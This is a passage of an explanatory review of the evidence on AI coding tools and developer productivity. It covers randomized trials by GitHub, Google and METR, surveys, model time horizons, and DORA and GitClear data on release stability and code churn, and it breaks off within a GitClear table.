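# Evidence on whether AI coding tools make developers more productive

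## How productivity is measured, and what the toolmakers' experiments found

AI coding tools use large language models to write or change software. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software projects, released its tool Copilot to the public in June 2022. By 2025, 84% of professional developers in one survey either used such a tool or wanted to. Companies pay for these tools because they expect their developers to get more done, but studies of whether they do have found very different results. In one experiment, developers using an AI tool finished a task in less than half the usual time, while in a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools. The results differ partly because the studies involved different tools, people and tasks, and partly because they measured different things.

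### From task to release

Work on software usually starts with a task, such as a bug to fix or a feature to add. A developer edits a separate copy of the project's code and saves the changes in small steps called commits. From time to time she builds the code, which turns it into a program that can run, and tests it. When the change looks finished, she opens a pull request, which proposes it to her colleagues. They review it and may ask for corrections. Once they approve, someone merges it into the main version of the project. Users get the change when the company releases that version.

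Companies handle these steps differently. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) reports that every pull request at Microsoft triggers automatic builds and tests and needs approval from at least one colleague. At the consulting firm Accenture, changes go into clients' live systems and pass through several rounds of checks. Before they had an AI tool, Accenture's developers completed about 0.13 pull requests a week, compared with 0.86 at Microsoft. The gap reflects differences in what each firm puts into a pull request and how it checks one, so it doesn't show how hard developers at either firm work.

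AI can enter this process at different points. A completion tool suggests the next lines while the developer types, and she accepts or ignores them. A coding agent takes on the whole task. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a language model that repeatedly edits a file or runs a test and receives the result, until it judges the task complete. The developer sets the goal and inspects the resulting pull request. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) cites a count of more than 456,000 pull requests from five agents in six months.

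The distinction between completion tools and agents is becoming less clear, though. Copilot began as a completion tool and now has an agent mode, as *Agentic Education* (2026) notes, so Copilot studies from 2022 and 2026 may concern very different products. The experiments below all date from 2022 to 2024 and tested completion tools, which Google tested together with two other editing aids. People still quote the results, although they are out of date.

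### What researchers count

The simplest way to measure productivity is to give every developer the same task and time them. This makes their times easy to compare, but it covers only one task, and coding is only part of a developer's job.

Other researchers count merged pull requests or similar units in people's ordinary work. This captures real work, but the size of the unit can change. Suppose a team finishes two features a week and submits each as one pull request. It then adopts an AI tool that makes pull requests easy to prepare, so it splits each feature into two pull requests, and a mistake in one of the four requires a fifth to repair it. The count has risen by 150%, from two to five, but users still get the same two features. Cui and colleagues argue that the scope of a pull request stays fairly stable within one organisation because custom determines it. That seems reasonable for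 a completion tool over a few months, but it is a less safe assumption where an agent opens the pull requests itself.

Asking developers how much faster they work is easy and captures things that logs don't record, but it measures what they believe about their speed. In *Dear Diary*, Butler, Suh and colleagues (2024) gave randomly chosen Microsoft engineers Copilot for three weeks. Those engineers came to see AI coding tools as more useful and enjoyable, but their trust in the code did not change. Only 106 of the 228 people who entered the study completed it and followed its rules, so these results come from a partly self-selected group.

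Companies ultimately want to deliver working changes that users need, and deliver them sooner. This is the hardest outcome to trace back to a tool, and none of the toolmakers' experiments below measured it.

Even within each of these approaches, researchers use different measures. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, 27 of them explicitly about productivity and the rest about related outcomes such as satisfaction. It found 187 different measures, of which a typical study used about five. Studies measured even "task completion time" in different ways. Some timed the tasks and reported minutes or percentages, some asked participants to rate their agreement with statements, and others relied on interviews. Readers can therefore often tell whether two studies found effects in the same direction, but not whether one effect was larger.

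Reported results also vary with the kind of measure. Wittig and colleagues classified 63% of 167 reported results as positive and 10% as negative, with most of the rest neutral. Of the results based on developers' perceptions, 71% were positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective measures. They treat these comparisons as exploratory because several results often came from one paper. Survey wording may account for some of the gap, because a developer who disagrees that a tool improved her productivity could mean that nothing changed or that she got slower. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern. It rates 59% of the effect sizes it collected as having a higher risk of bias, and these tended to be larger than the others.

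### The trials of Copilot and Google's tools

The companies that make the tools ran several of the best-known studies as randomized trials. These trials assign developers at random to work with or without the tool, so the groups otherwise differ only by chance. Chance differences can still be large in small groups, so researchers report a confidence interval, the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. If that range includes zero, the data are compatible with the tool having no effect.

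Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, ran the earliest of these trials in May and June 2022. They hired 95 programmers through the freelancing site Upwork, most of them aged 25 to 34 and many from India and Pakistan, and gave 45 of them Copilot. Everyone had to write a toy web server in JavaScript that read a request as text and returned the right response, without handling real network traffic. The task was complete when the code passed twelve automatic tests, which participants could see. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

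Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161. That is 55.8% less time (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%), which means working at about 2.3 times the speed, not "55% faster" as people often put it. Participants estimated a gain of about 35%. Programmers who coded for more hours a day gained more, as did those aged 25 to 44. Less experienced programmers also seemed to gain more, though that estimate fell just short of statistical significance.

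The averages leave out the people who never finished, 10 with Copilot and 15 without, and dropping out was not random. If the slowest people were the most likely to quit, the control group lost more of them, and the true gain would be larger than the reported one. The task is a bigger limitation, because a small, self-contained program with a clear specification and ready-made tests is close to ideal for a completion tool. Peng and colleagues also did not examine code quality. Peng worked at Microsoft, two of the three coauthors worked at GitHub, and the third was at MIT. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, calls the reported gain the most often repeated productivity figure in the literature it gathered.

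In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Google researchers Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) started from Peng's task and looked for one closer to Google engineers' regular work. They chose adding a message-logging service to unfamiliar code, a task that spanned ten files and 474 lines and involved the company's internal systems. In the summer of 2024, 96 Google engineers took part. Half of them had three AI features: code completion, a tool that adapts pasted code to its new place, and one that turns written instructions into code edits.

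Engineers with the AI features averaged 96 minutes and the others 114, a statistically significant difference before adjustment. After Paradis and colleagues adjusted for seniority, daily coding hours and how often people already used AI, their best estimate was about 21% less time with the AI features. The interval ran from roughly 40% less to 3% more, so the trial suggests a gain but doesn't rule out no effect. Engineers who coded at least five hours a day appeared to benefit more, and senior engineers slightly more, but neither difference was statistically significant. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, found that less experienced developers benefited more. All nine authors of the Google trial worked at the company, and they acknowledge the risk in evaluating their own team's tools.

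Cui and colleagues studied daily work rather than set tasks, using trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Between September 2022 and December 2023, these companies gave some developers Copilot before others. After exclusions, the data covered 4,867 people. Developers who used the tool completed 26% more pull requests a week, with a standard error of 10.3 points (a 95% interval of about 6% to 46%).

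That number is hard to interpret because many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited had signed up after two weeks. Comparing everybody with access to everybody without it, at Microsoft and Accenture together, gives a rise of 4.7%, which is compatible with no effect. Cui and colleagues used a standard method to estimate, from such differences, Copilot's effect on the people whom the offer persuaded to use it. They gave most weight to the weeks when use differed most between the groups. Without this weighting, the estimate is 19% and its interval includes zero.

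The results also varied by company, from 18% at Accenture to 27% at Microsoft and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically significant on its own. The evidence on quality was mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a somewhat larger share of the Copilot users' work, while at Accenture the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17%. Microsoft was the only firm with records of seniority. Its newer employees raised their output by 27% to 39%, depending on the measure, and longer-serving ones by 8% to 13%, but the estimates were too noisy to establish that the two groups differed. Two of the six authors worked at Microsoft and the others at Princeton, MIT and the Wharton School.

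The Google and Cui estimates are closer than they first appear. A developer who needs 21% less time per task could finish about 27% more tasks in the same hours, which is close to the Cui estimate. The match may be partly luck, because both estimates have wide confidence intervals. Developers also spend much of their day on things other than coding, so a 21% saving in coding time should increase finished work by less than 27%.

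### GitHub's trial of code quality

Speed is a poor measure of productivity if the code is worse. GitHub addressed that concern in a November 2024 blog post, *Does GitHub Copilot improve code quality?* GitHub had recruited 243 developers with at least five years of Python experience to write part of a web server for fictional restaurant reviews. Of the 202 valid submissions, 104 came from developers with Copilot. GitHub reported that developers with Copilot were 53.2% more likely to pass all ten tests of whether the code worked.

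Developers who had passed all the tests then reviewed the submissions without knowing which ones involved Copilot. They found one "code error" per 18.2 lines in the Copilot group and one per 16.0 lines in the other. GitHub used the term for faults of style and structure, such as unclear names, long lines, missing documentation and repeated code, rather than for malfunctions. The reviewers also rated Copilot code 2% to 4% higher on qualities such as readability, and were 5% more likely to approve it.

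Dan Cîmpianu, a developer in Romania, attacked the study soon afterwards, as Computing reported in *Does GitHub's Copilot AI really "improve code quality"?* He called the task a routine exercise that Copilot's training data probably covered well, and argued that the errors were mostly matters of style. He also noticed that GitHub reported 1,293 reviews, although it wrote that at least ten people reviewed each submission, which would require at least 2,020. This discrepancy is hard to explain from GitHub's own description. His complaint that participants judged one another is weaker, because the reviewers did not know who had used Copilot. Cîmpianu was open about his dislike of AI hype, but his objection to the task is fair and applies equally to the toy server of 2022.

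### How far the conflict of interest matters

Microsoft and GitHub benefit when Copilot looks good, and the same people recur in their studies. Sida Peng of Microsoft co-wrote both the freelancer experiment and the three-company paper, and GitHub thanks him for help with the quality trial. These ties are no reason to dismiss the comparisons, because the groups were randomly assigned and a sponsor's hopes cannot make one group work faster.

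Randomization still leaves the sponsor free to choose the rest of the design, such as using a small web server as the task and paying participants for speed. Companies can also leave disappointing trials unpublished, and *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) warns that favourable results may be more likely to be published, especially when a vendor did the work. One safeguard is to publish a trial's plan before it starts. Cui and colleagues could not do this because the companies had run the trials for their own purposes. Their entry in a public trial registry, *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work* (2024), dates from ten months after the last trial ended.

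The researchers disclosed that Accenture had abandoned an earlier trial after layoffs removed 42% of the participants. Among those who remained, Copilot was estimated to reduce pull requests by 39%, but the estimate was so uncertain that the result could easily be due to chance. Including this trial lowers the combined gain from 26% to 21%. Google also published an adjusted estimate that its own researchers described as not statistically significant. Outsiders know about these two disappointing results because the companies let researchers publish them, but cannot tell how many other trials were kept internal.

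## METR's trial of experienced open-source developers, and its follow-up

METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, and it doesn't sell coding tools. It studies programmers because AI that made them much faster could also speed up AI development. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's trial, which found that AI tools slowed developers down by 19%. The participants did real work on projects they knew well. They defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI on it, so splitting the work into more pull requests could not make AI look better.

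### How the trial worked

METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code and set high standards for contributions. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Each developer listed tasks that she wanted to do anyway, splitting longer ones into pieces of two hours or less where she could. She forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then flipped a simulated coin for each task to decide whether she could use AI on it. Because METR randomized tasks rather than people, every developer worked both with and without AI.

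On tasks where AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. On the others, they could not use generative AI. They did the tasks in whatever order they preferred and usually recorded their screens. When a change was ready, they opened a pull request, made the corrections reviewers asked for, and reported how long they had actively worked, excluding days spent waiting for a reviewer.

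Most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat and an agent that can search and edit files and run commands. They used it mainly with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Developers used the agent on 55% of the AI tasks, so the trial covered an early kind of coding agent, unlike the toolmakers' trials of completion tools.

### Measured and perceived speed

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Becker and colleagues define the effect of AI as

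*S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A negative *S* means that AI saved time. Before the work, the developers' forecasts implied an *S* of −24%, and after the study they estimated −20%. The measured value was +19%. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) gives a confidence interval of +2% to +39% for this value.

On average, the developers forecast a time saving equivalent to cutting a 60-minute task to about 46 minutes with AI. Afterward, their average estimate was equivalent to about 48 minutes, a saving of 12. The measured effect implies that the task would take about 71 minutes with AI, 11 more than without it.

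Simply dividing one group's average time by the other's gives a larger slowdown, 34%. This is partly because chance had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Developers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 for the rest. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression, a statistical model that here compares tasks of similar forecast length:

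log *T* = α + β·*AI* + δ·log *F* + ε

*T* is the time a task took, and *F* is the developer's forecast of its time without AI. *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, α and δ are estimated constants, and ε is the remaining variation. The effect is *S* = *e*^β − 1, so a β of about 0.17 corresponds to the 19% slowdown. The correction is sound because developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so the flip could not influence the forecasts. The difference in difficulty accounts for much of the gap between 34% and 19%. The logarithms probably account for some of the rest, since they keep a few very long tasks from dominating the result.

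The developers reported their own task times, but these can be checked against the screen recordings. On tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% by recording length and 24% by the developers' reports.

Outside experts made even less accurate forecasts than the participants. Becker and colleagues described the trial to 34 people in economics and 54 in machine learning, and offered them money for accurate forecasts. On average, the economists expected AI to cut completion time by 39% and the machine-learning experts expected a 38% cut. None of the machine-learning experts predicted a slowdown.

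Developers were wrong about AI's average effect but partly right about which tasks suited it. AI did not slow them down on the one-third of tasks where they forecast the largest time savings, and the slowdown was larger where they forecast smaller savings.

### The search for an explanation

METR's staff labelled 143 hours of screen recordings and analysed the 84 hours that passed their quality checks. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting for it. They also spent time writing prompts and somewhat more time idle; one developer said he went on Twitter while the AI worked.

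Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. All of them said they had to modify AI code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before he threw the changes away and did it himself.

Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible explanations and sorted them by the evidence for each.

| Evidence that it contributed | Possible explanations |
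|---|---|
| Supported (5) | Developers expected too much of AI; they knew the code very well; the projects were large and complex; AI output was unreliable; AI lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge of the project |
| Unclear (9) | Developers overused AI because of the experiment; the tasks were unrepresentative; AI led developers to do more than the task required; the order of work biased the times; developers traded speed for ease; first drafts of pull requests were worse; developers used AI less skilfully than most; AI responded slowly; better ways of using the models existed |
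| Unlikely (6) | The editor was unfamiliar; developers broke the rules or barely used AI; unfinished tasks biased the result; the measure of time was faulty; the statistical method was faulty; the models were out of date |

The five supported explanations are consistent with one another. These developers already knew where a change belonged and which unusual cases it had to handle, while the AI often did not. One developer compared the AI to a new contributor to the project. A developer who already knows the answer gains little from a suggestion and still has to check it. But Becker and colleagues call this part of their analysis speculative, because the trial was too small to test 20 explanations separately.

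"Trading speed for ease" might explain part of the gap between perceived and measured speed. One developer said that working with AI "felt like less effort", although another noticed no difference. After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. People may keep a tool because it makes work more pleasant, and may mistake that ease for speed, but the trial did not test this directly.

### Objections to the trial

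The trial had only sixteen developers, and the lower end of the interval is close to zero. Becker and colleagues reply that the slowdown appeared under several statistical methods and affected three quarters of the developers. That makes it less likely that the result depends on the choice of method, but sixteen other developers might still have produced a different one. A reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, assumed that results vary between such trials as much as they do in medicine and economics. It put the probability of a true slowdown at 66% to 79%, and found that repeat trials could plausibly show anything from 55% less time with AI to 193% more. Those numbers depend heavily on the assumption, but they are a reason not to treat the 19% slowdown as a constant.

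Another objection is that the developers had too little practice. While 93% had used tools such as ChatGPT, only 44% had used Cursor before. METR gave them basic training and occasional advice. Those with earlier Cursor experience slowed down about as much as the rest, and leaving out each person's first eight AI tasks made little difference. The slowdown also showed no clear change over the first 50 hours of use. The one developer with more than 50 hours worked faster with AI. He may have learned to use it well or, as Becker and colleagues point out, grown worse at working without it. Because only one developer had that much experience, the trial provides weaker evidence against a slow benefit from practice than against a quick one.

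METR accepts that the developers' unusual familiarity with the code limits what the trial can show. AI slowed developers more on the kinds of task they knew best. It could help a great deal on unfamiliar work. One developer, who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at steps such as a commit) for the first time, thought he would have needed three more hours without AI. Becker and colleagues write that their findings are compatible with large gains on new projects or in unfamiliar code. The 19% slowdown therefore does not contradict the shorter times that Peng and colleagues found on a small program written from scratch.

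Developers might also have done more work on the AI tasks. They wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast time on those tasks, though the difference was not statistically significant and longer code is not necessarily better. Developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks slowed down less than the others. This is evidence against extra work causing the slowdown, but it relies on the developers having judged their own tasks correctly.

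### The follow-up that developers did not want to finish

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, including coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten developers returned from the first trial and 47 joined, many of them from smaller or newer projects. They submitted more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. METR again randomly assigned whether a developer could use AI on each task, but now paid developers $50 an hour.

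| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both follow-up intervals include zero, so neither result establishes a speedup. The change from +19% to −18% also does not show how much the tools improved, because six of the original developers did not return. Bowley (2026) objected in *METR's developer productivity research* to posts that presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any improvement.

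The main problem was a selection effect, because the developers and tasks in the trial differed from those left out. More developers than before refused to do half of their work without AI, so the trial lost some of the people who expected the most from AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said in METR's surveys that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

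Suppose AI cuts one of a developer's tasks from 20 hours to two and makes no difference to another. She submits only the second task because she fears having to do the first by hand. The trial then finds no effect, although AI saves her 18 hours. One participant admitted to avoiding tasks like the first.

Some developers also left tasks unfinished when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. If the abandoned tasks were the slow ones, the recorded times without AI would be too short, which would again hide a speedup. METR thinks that developers' higher expectations of AI caused most of the selection, but that cutting the pay by two thirds probably contributed.

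Agents made it harder to measure how long a task took, because a developer can work on one task while an agent runs on another. AI looks slower if she counts the agent's whole running time than if she counts only the minutes she spent giving instructions and checking the result. Some participants also said that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for instance in how many tests they wrote, so comparing times alone could miss differences in quality. METR judged these problems less serious than the missing people and tasks.

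METR concludes that the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates. It bases this partly on conversations with developers, whose beliefs about their own speed had been badly wrong in the first trial. The tasks that developers withheld are stronger evidence, because developers had been partly right about which tasks suited AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the follow-up data, also supports METR's conclusion. It estimated a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Leaving out more tasks of that kind would lower the average speedup, but nobody knows by how much.

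### What technical workers reported in 2026

METR then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and published the results in May. Of these, 87 were software engineers, and most of the others were researchers, academics, students, founders or managers. METR distinguished the speed of their work from its value. For example, someone who uses AI to build a chart in an hour instead of a day has gained much less than a day's worth of useful work if she would never have spent a day on it.

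The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, or in 67% less time. The median reported gain in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. On one version, respondents put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

METR gives several reasons to doubt these answers. Participants in its first trial had misjudged AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew that result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group, although they may have overcorrected or done different work. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and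 they may have been unusually interested in AI.

The same doubts apply to surveys inside AI companies. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR objected to the weight the company had put on a survey of how its staff used its models. Among other reasons, METR cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

### How far the models have moved

Developers completed most of the first trial's tasks in February and March 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. METR tracks this improvement by measuring models' time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

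The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of about 12, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models were still improving rapidly at skills useful for AI research, and that their abilities were getting harder to measure.

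The individual figures are rough. Cotra, who works at METR, gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which is wide because the tests contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR (2026) had already increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more that January, but only from 14 to 31. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This complicates comparisons with early models more than comparisons among models since March 2025, because all the growth since then was above 30 minutes.

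A longer time horizon does not translate directly into time saved for a developer. It describes what a model can do alone, usually on tasks with a clear test of success, whereas developers in the first trial complained about unwritten knowledge and project standards. Models remain weaker where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, and that OpenAI found its models did worse on real tasks from employees than on the more checkable tasks in METR's original set. Still, the tools of late 2026 are so much stronger than those of early 2025 that the 19% slowdown is no longer a reasonable estimate of their effect, even for the same developers.

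METR's newest experiment avoids asking anyone to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from the end of November, randomly assigned participants to work with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same program for training an AI model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because everyone had the same task, nobody could withhold the tasks that AI would help with most. However, the pilot covers only one task, whose result is easy to measure. It also compares two AI models with each other, so it can't show how much faster people work with either model than without AI.

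## DORA and GitClear on failed releases, rewritten code and duplication

The trials described so far stopped measuring when a task was complete or a pull request was ready to merge, so a change that broke the product a week later still counted as finished work. Two organisations have looked at what happens after that point. DORA, a research group that joined Google Cloud in 2018, surveyed technology workers every year about how well their releases went. GitClear, a company that sells code analysis tools, studies records of the changes developers make to code.

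### How DORA measured AI use and delivery

For *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2024), DORA asked respondents how much they relied on AI, in general and for particular tasks. DORA found that a person's answers to seven of these questions tended to be similar, and combined them into one score called AI adoption. The seven questions cover general reliance and reliance for writing code, summarising information, explaining code, optimising code, writing documentation and writing tests. A high score means someone considers AI important to their work, but it does not show which tool they used or how much of the code came from it.

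Respondents also described the main application or service they worked on. From those answers DORA built two measures.

| Measure | What goes into it |
|---|---|
| Delivery throughput | How long a finished change takes to reach users; how often the team releases; how quickly it recovers from a failed release |
| Delivery stability | How many releases cause failures that need a quick fix or a reversal; how many releases are unplanned repairs of bugs that users met |

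A team can release more often while its stability gets worse. Suppose a team makes 20 planned releases a month, and two of them fail and each need an emergency repair. Repairs count as releases too, so the total is 22, of which 9% failed. With AI the team makes 30 planned releases, but six fail and need repairs. The total rises to 36, partly because there are more repairs, and the failure rate rises to 17%.

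### The 2024 estimates

DORA estimated how each outcome differed when a respondent's AI adoption was 25% higher.

| Outcome | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Documentation quality | +7.5% |
| Code quality | +3.4% |
| Speed of code review | +3.1% |
| Individual productivity | +2.1% |
| Delivery throughput | −1.5% |
| Time spent on valuable work | −2.6% |
| Delivery stability | −7.2% |

These percentages describe changes in survey measures, so a 7.2% fall in stability does not mean that 7.2% more releases failed. DORA called the effect on throughput small but "likely negative", and was more confident about the effect on stability.

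Nearly 3,000 people took part in DORA's 2024 survey. DORA split them at random among three versions of the questionnaire, only one of which covered AI in depth, so some of the AI estimates may rest on far fewer answers. The figure of 39,000 often given as the sample size is the number of people who had answered DORA's surveys over a decade.

### Whether AI caused the instability

DORA put its delivery results under the heading "AI is hurting delivery performance", but its data can't establish that because respondents reported every outcome themselves. "Productivity" is how effective they felt, which was a poor guide to actual speed in METR's first trial. "Code quality" is how satisfied they were with the code, and DORA suggested that people may accept worse code once AI can help them make sense of it. Failed releases are more concrete, but respondents still have to know or remember how many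 there were, and almost a third of the sample were managers or senior executives.

The survey also measured each person at only one point in time. It compared people who relied on AI more with people who relied on it less. Teams whose releases keep failing might turn to AI for help, which would also link AI use to failed releases. DORA adjusted for other differences between respondents, but the adjustment depends on its assumptions about which factors influence which. DORA acknowledges in its methodology chapter that it "didn't do longitudinal studies or a proper experiment".

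Another weakness is that DORA asked respondents about their own use of AI but about the performance of their whole team's application. It assumed that heavy users tend to work in teams where others are heavy users too. To defend this assumption, it simulated two countries whose average heights differ by eight inches. When it drew one person from each, the taller person came from the taller country 97% of the time. Eight inches is a large gap compared with the normal variation in height, whereas the effects DORA estimated for AI are only a few per cent. DORA conceded that smaller differences could more easily mislead.

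DORA's preferred explanation was that AI had made changes larger. A developer who can produce more code in the same time may put more into each change. Larger changes are harder to review, can break more things and make faults harder to find. DORA's earlier research had linked them to slower and less stable delivery. But the claim that AI made changes larger was a hypothesis, which DORA called "possible, even likely". DORA also found that heavier AI users reported faster reviews, although larger changes should take longer to review. It raised the possibility that reviewers were checking less carefully. Later data from the analytics vendor Faros gives the hypothesis some support. Its *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* links AI use to pull requests that were 154% larger in its 2025 data and 51% larger in its 2026 data.

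The same DORA survey found a similar pattern for internal developer platforms, the shared tools that many companies build so developers can test and release software without waiting for another team. Platform users reported 8% higher productivity than other respondents, but 8% lower throughput and 14% lower stability. DORA suggested that teams with unstable software may build platforms to fix the problem, or that developers take more risks when they can quickly reverse a bad change. Both explanations could apply to AI. DORA was also puzzled to find that companies with steadier priorities had slower and less stable delivery. The 2024 figures are therefore a reason to watch failure rates after adopting AI, but a poor basis for predicting how much they will rise.

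### From the 2025 survey to the last one

In June and July 2025, DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 people, 95% of whom relied on AI. According to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), greater AI adoption was now associated with higher throughput, but still with more instability. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, wrote in a review of the year that AI improved throughput, "but often at the cost of stability" (Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*).

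DORA interprets the change to mean that teams have adapted to work faster with AI, while their testing and release systems have not caught up. The author Gene Kim, in his foreword, calls the earlier result "the DORA 2024 anomaly". Either may be right, but the tools had also improved, and DORA did not follow the same teams from year to year. It reported the 2025 effects relative to how widely answers varied, instead of as percentages, so readers can't tell whether the link with instability grew or shrank. The change of direction in throughput is less surprising because the 2024 estimate was close to zero. The link with instability deserves more weight because it appeared in both surveys.

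The 2025 report's main claim is that AI is an "amplifier" that helps well-run organisations and worsens the problems of struggling ones. Kim gives the example of a trial at Adidas. Teams that could test and release their software independently reported productivity gains of 20% to 30%, while those tied to the company's central business systems saw little or no benefit. This is plausible, since faster coding does little for a team that spends its time waiting. But Kim took the case from a book he co-wrote in favour of coding with AI, and the teams differed in more than their release process.

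DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) turned the 2025 findings into a calculator for estimating the return on money spent on AI. In its worked example, a company goes from 50 releases a year to 56, and its failure rate goes from 5% to 6%. Each failure lasts four hours, at $100,000 an hour:

- before AI: 50 × 5% × 4 × $100,000 = $1,000,000
- with AI: 56 × 6% × 4 × $100,000 = $1,344,000

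InfoQ (2026) attributes the extra $344,000 to the higher failure rate, but $120,000 of it would arise even at the old rate because the company releases more often. More importantly, the 5% and 6% failure rates are assumptions that users can replace with their own numbers. DORA calls the calculations a "high-uncertainty estimate".

The example also counts $11 million in developers' time saved, far more than the failures cost. DORA argues that developers gain more time from AI than they lose to instability, because AI adoption had a stronger link with individual effectiveness than with instability. That comparison can't show a net gain in time, because both are survey scores and neither measures hours. DORA also expects the instability to be temporary, part of a dip that organisations go through before they benefit from a new technology. Its surveys can't test this either, because that would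 require following the same teams over time.

*The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post, credits DORA's report with finding that incidents per pull request had risen by 242%. Faros lists nearly the same figure, 242.7%, among its own findings for 2026. *AI Engineering the Acceleration Whiplash*, a repost of Faros's text, explains that the figure compares teams with low and high AI adoption. It first describes the result as a tripled probability of an incident per merged change, then corrects this because one pull request can be linked to several incidents. The figure is worth investigating, but it comes from a company that sells engineering analytics, and it doesn't confirm DORA's survey, although the blog post implies that it does.

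*DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026) reports that DORA announced in September 2026 that it would run no survey and publish no annual report that year, so there will be no 2026 survey to compare with earlier results. In December 2025, DORA (2025) was still inviting readers to wait for one. DORA said it wanted to move faster than a yearly survey allowed and to rely more on interviews and observation. Circei, who runs Waydev, another analytics company, thinks the decision is sensible but warns that comparisons between companies will now come from vendors like his. He describes DORA as having had no product to sell. That is too generous, because Google, which runs DORA, sells AI coding tools, although the 2024 findings did little to promote them.

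Jennifer Riggins, a journalist who covered the decision for the publication LeadDev, also regrets the loss of an industry-wide survey. In an interview in Coelho (2026), *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins*, she recalled that 61% of developers in the 2025 survey had never used an agent. DORA's results therefore mostly describe developers who used chatbots and completion tools, and the survey ended just as agents were taking over much of the coding.

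### What GitClear counts

GitClear looks at the code itself, sorting each changed line by what the developer did with it. Three of its measures have attracted most of the attention. Suppose a developer working on an online shop has ten lines of code that calculate delivery charges.

- If she cuts the ten lines out of the checkout page and pastes them into a file that several pages can share, GitClear counts ten **moved** lines. Moving code usually means that someone is reorganising it for reuse.
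- If she instead adds the same ten lines to two different pages in one commit, GitClear counts them as **copy-pasted**. When the delivery charges change, someone will have to find and correct both copies.
- If she adds the lines to the project on Monday and deletes or substantially rewrites them the following Monday, they have **churned**. GitClear's limit is two weeks.

Harding and Kloster (2024), in *Coding on Copilot*, applied these definitions to 153 million lines of code changed between January 2020 and December 2023. DevClass reported that about two thirds of the lines came from private companies that had agreed to share anonymised data, and the rest from open-source projects, mostly run by Google, Facebook and Microsoft.

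| Year | Added | Moved | Copy-pasted | Churned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 39.2% | 25.0% | 8.3% | 3.3% |
| 2021 | 39.5% | 24.8% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
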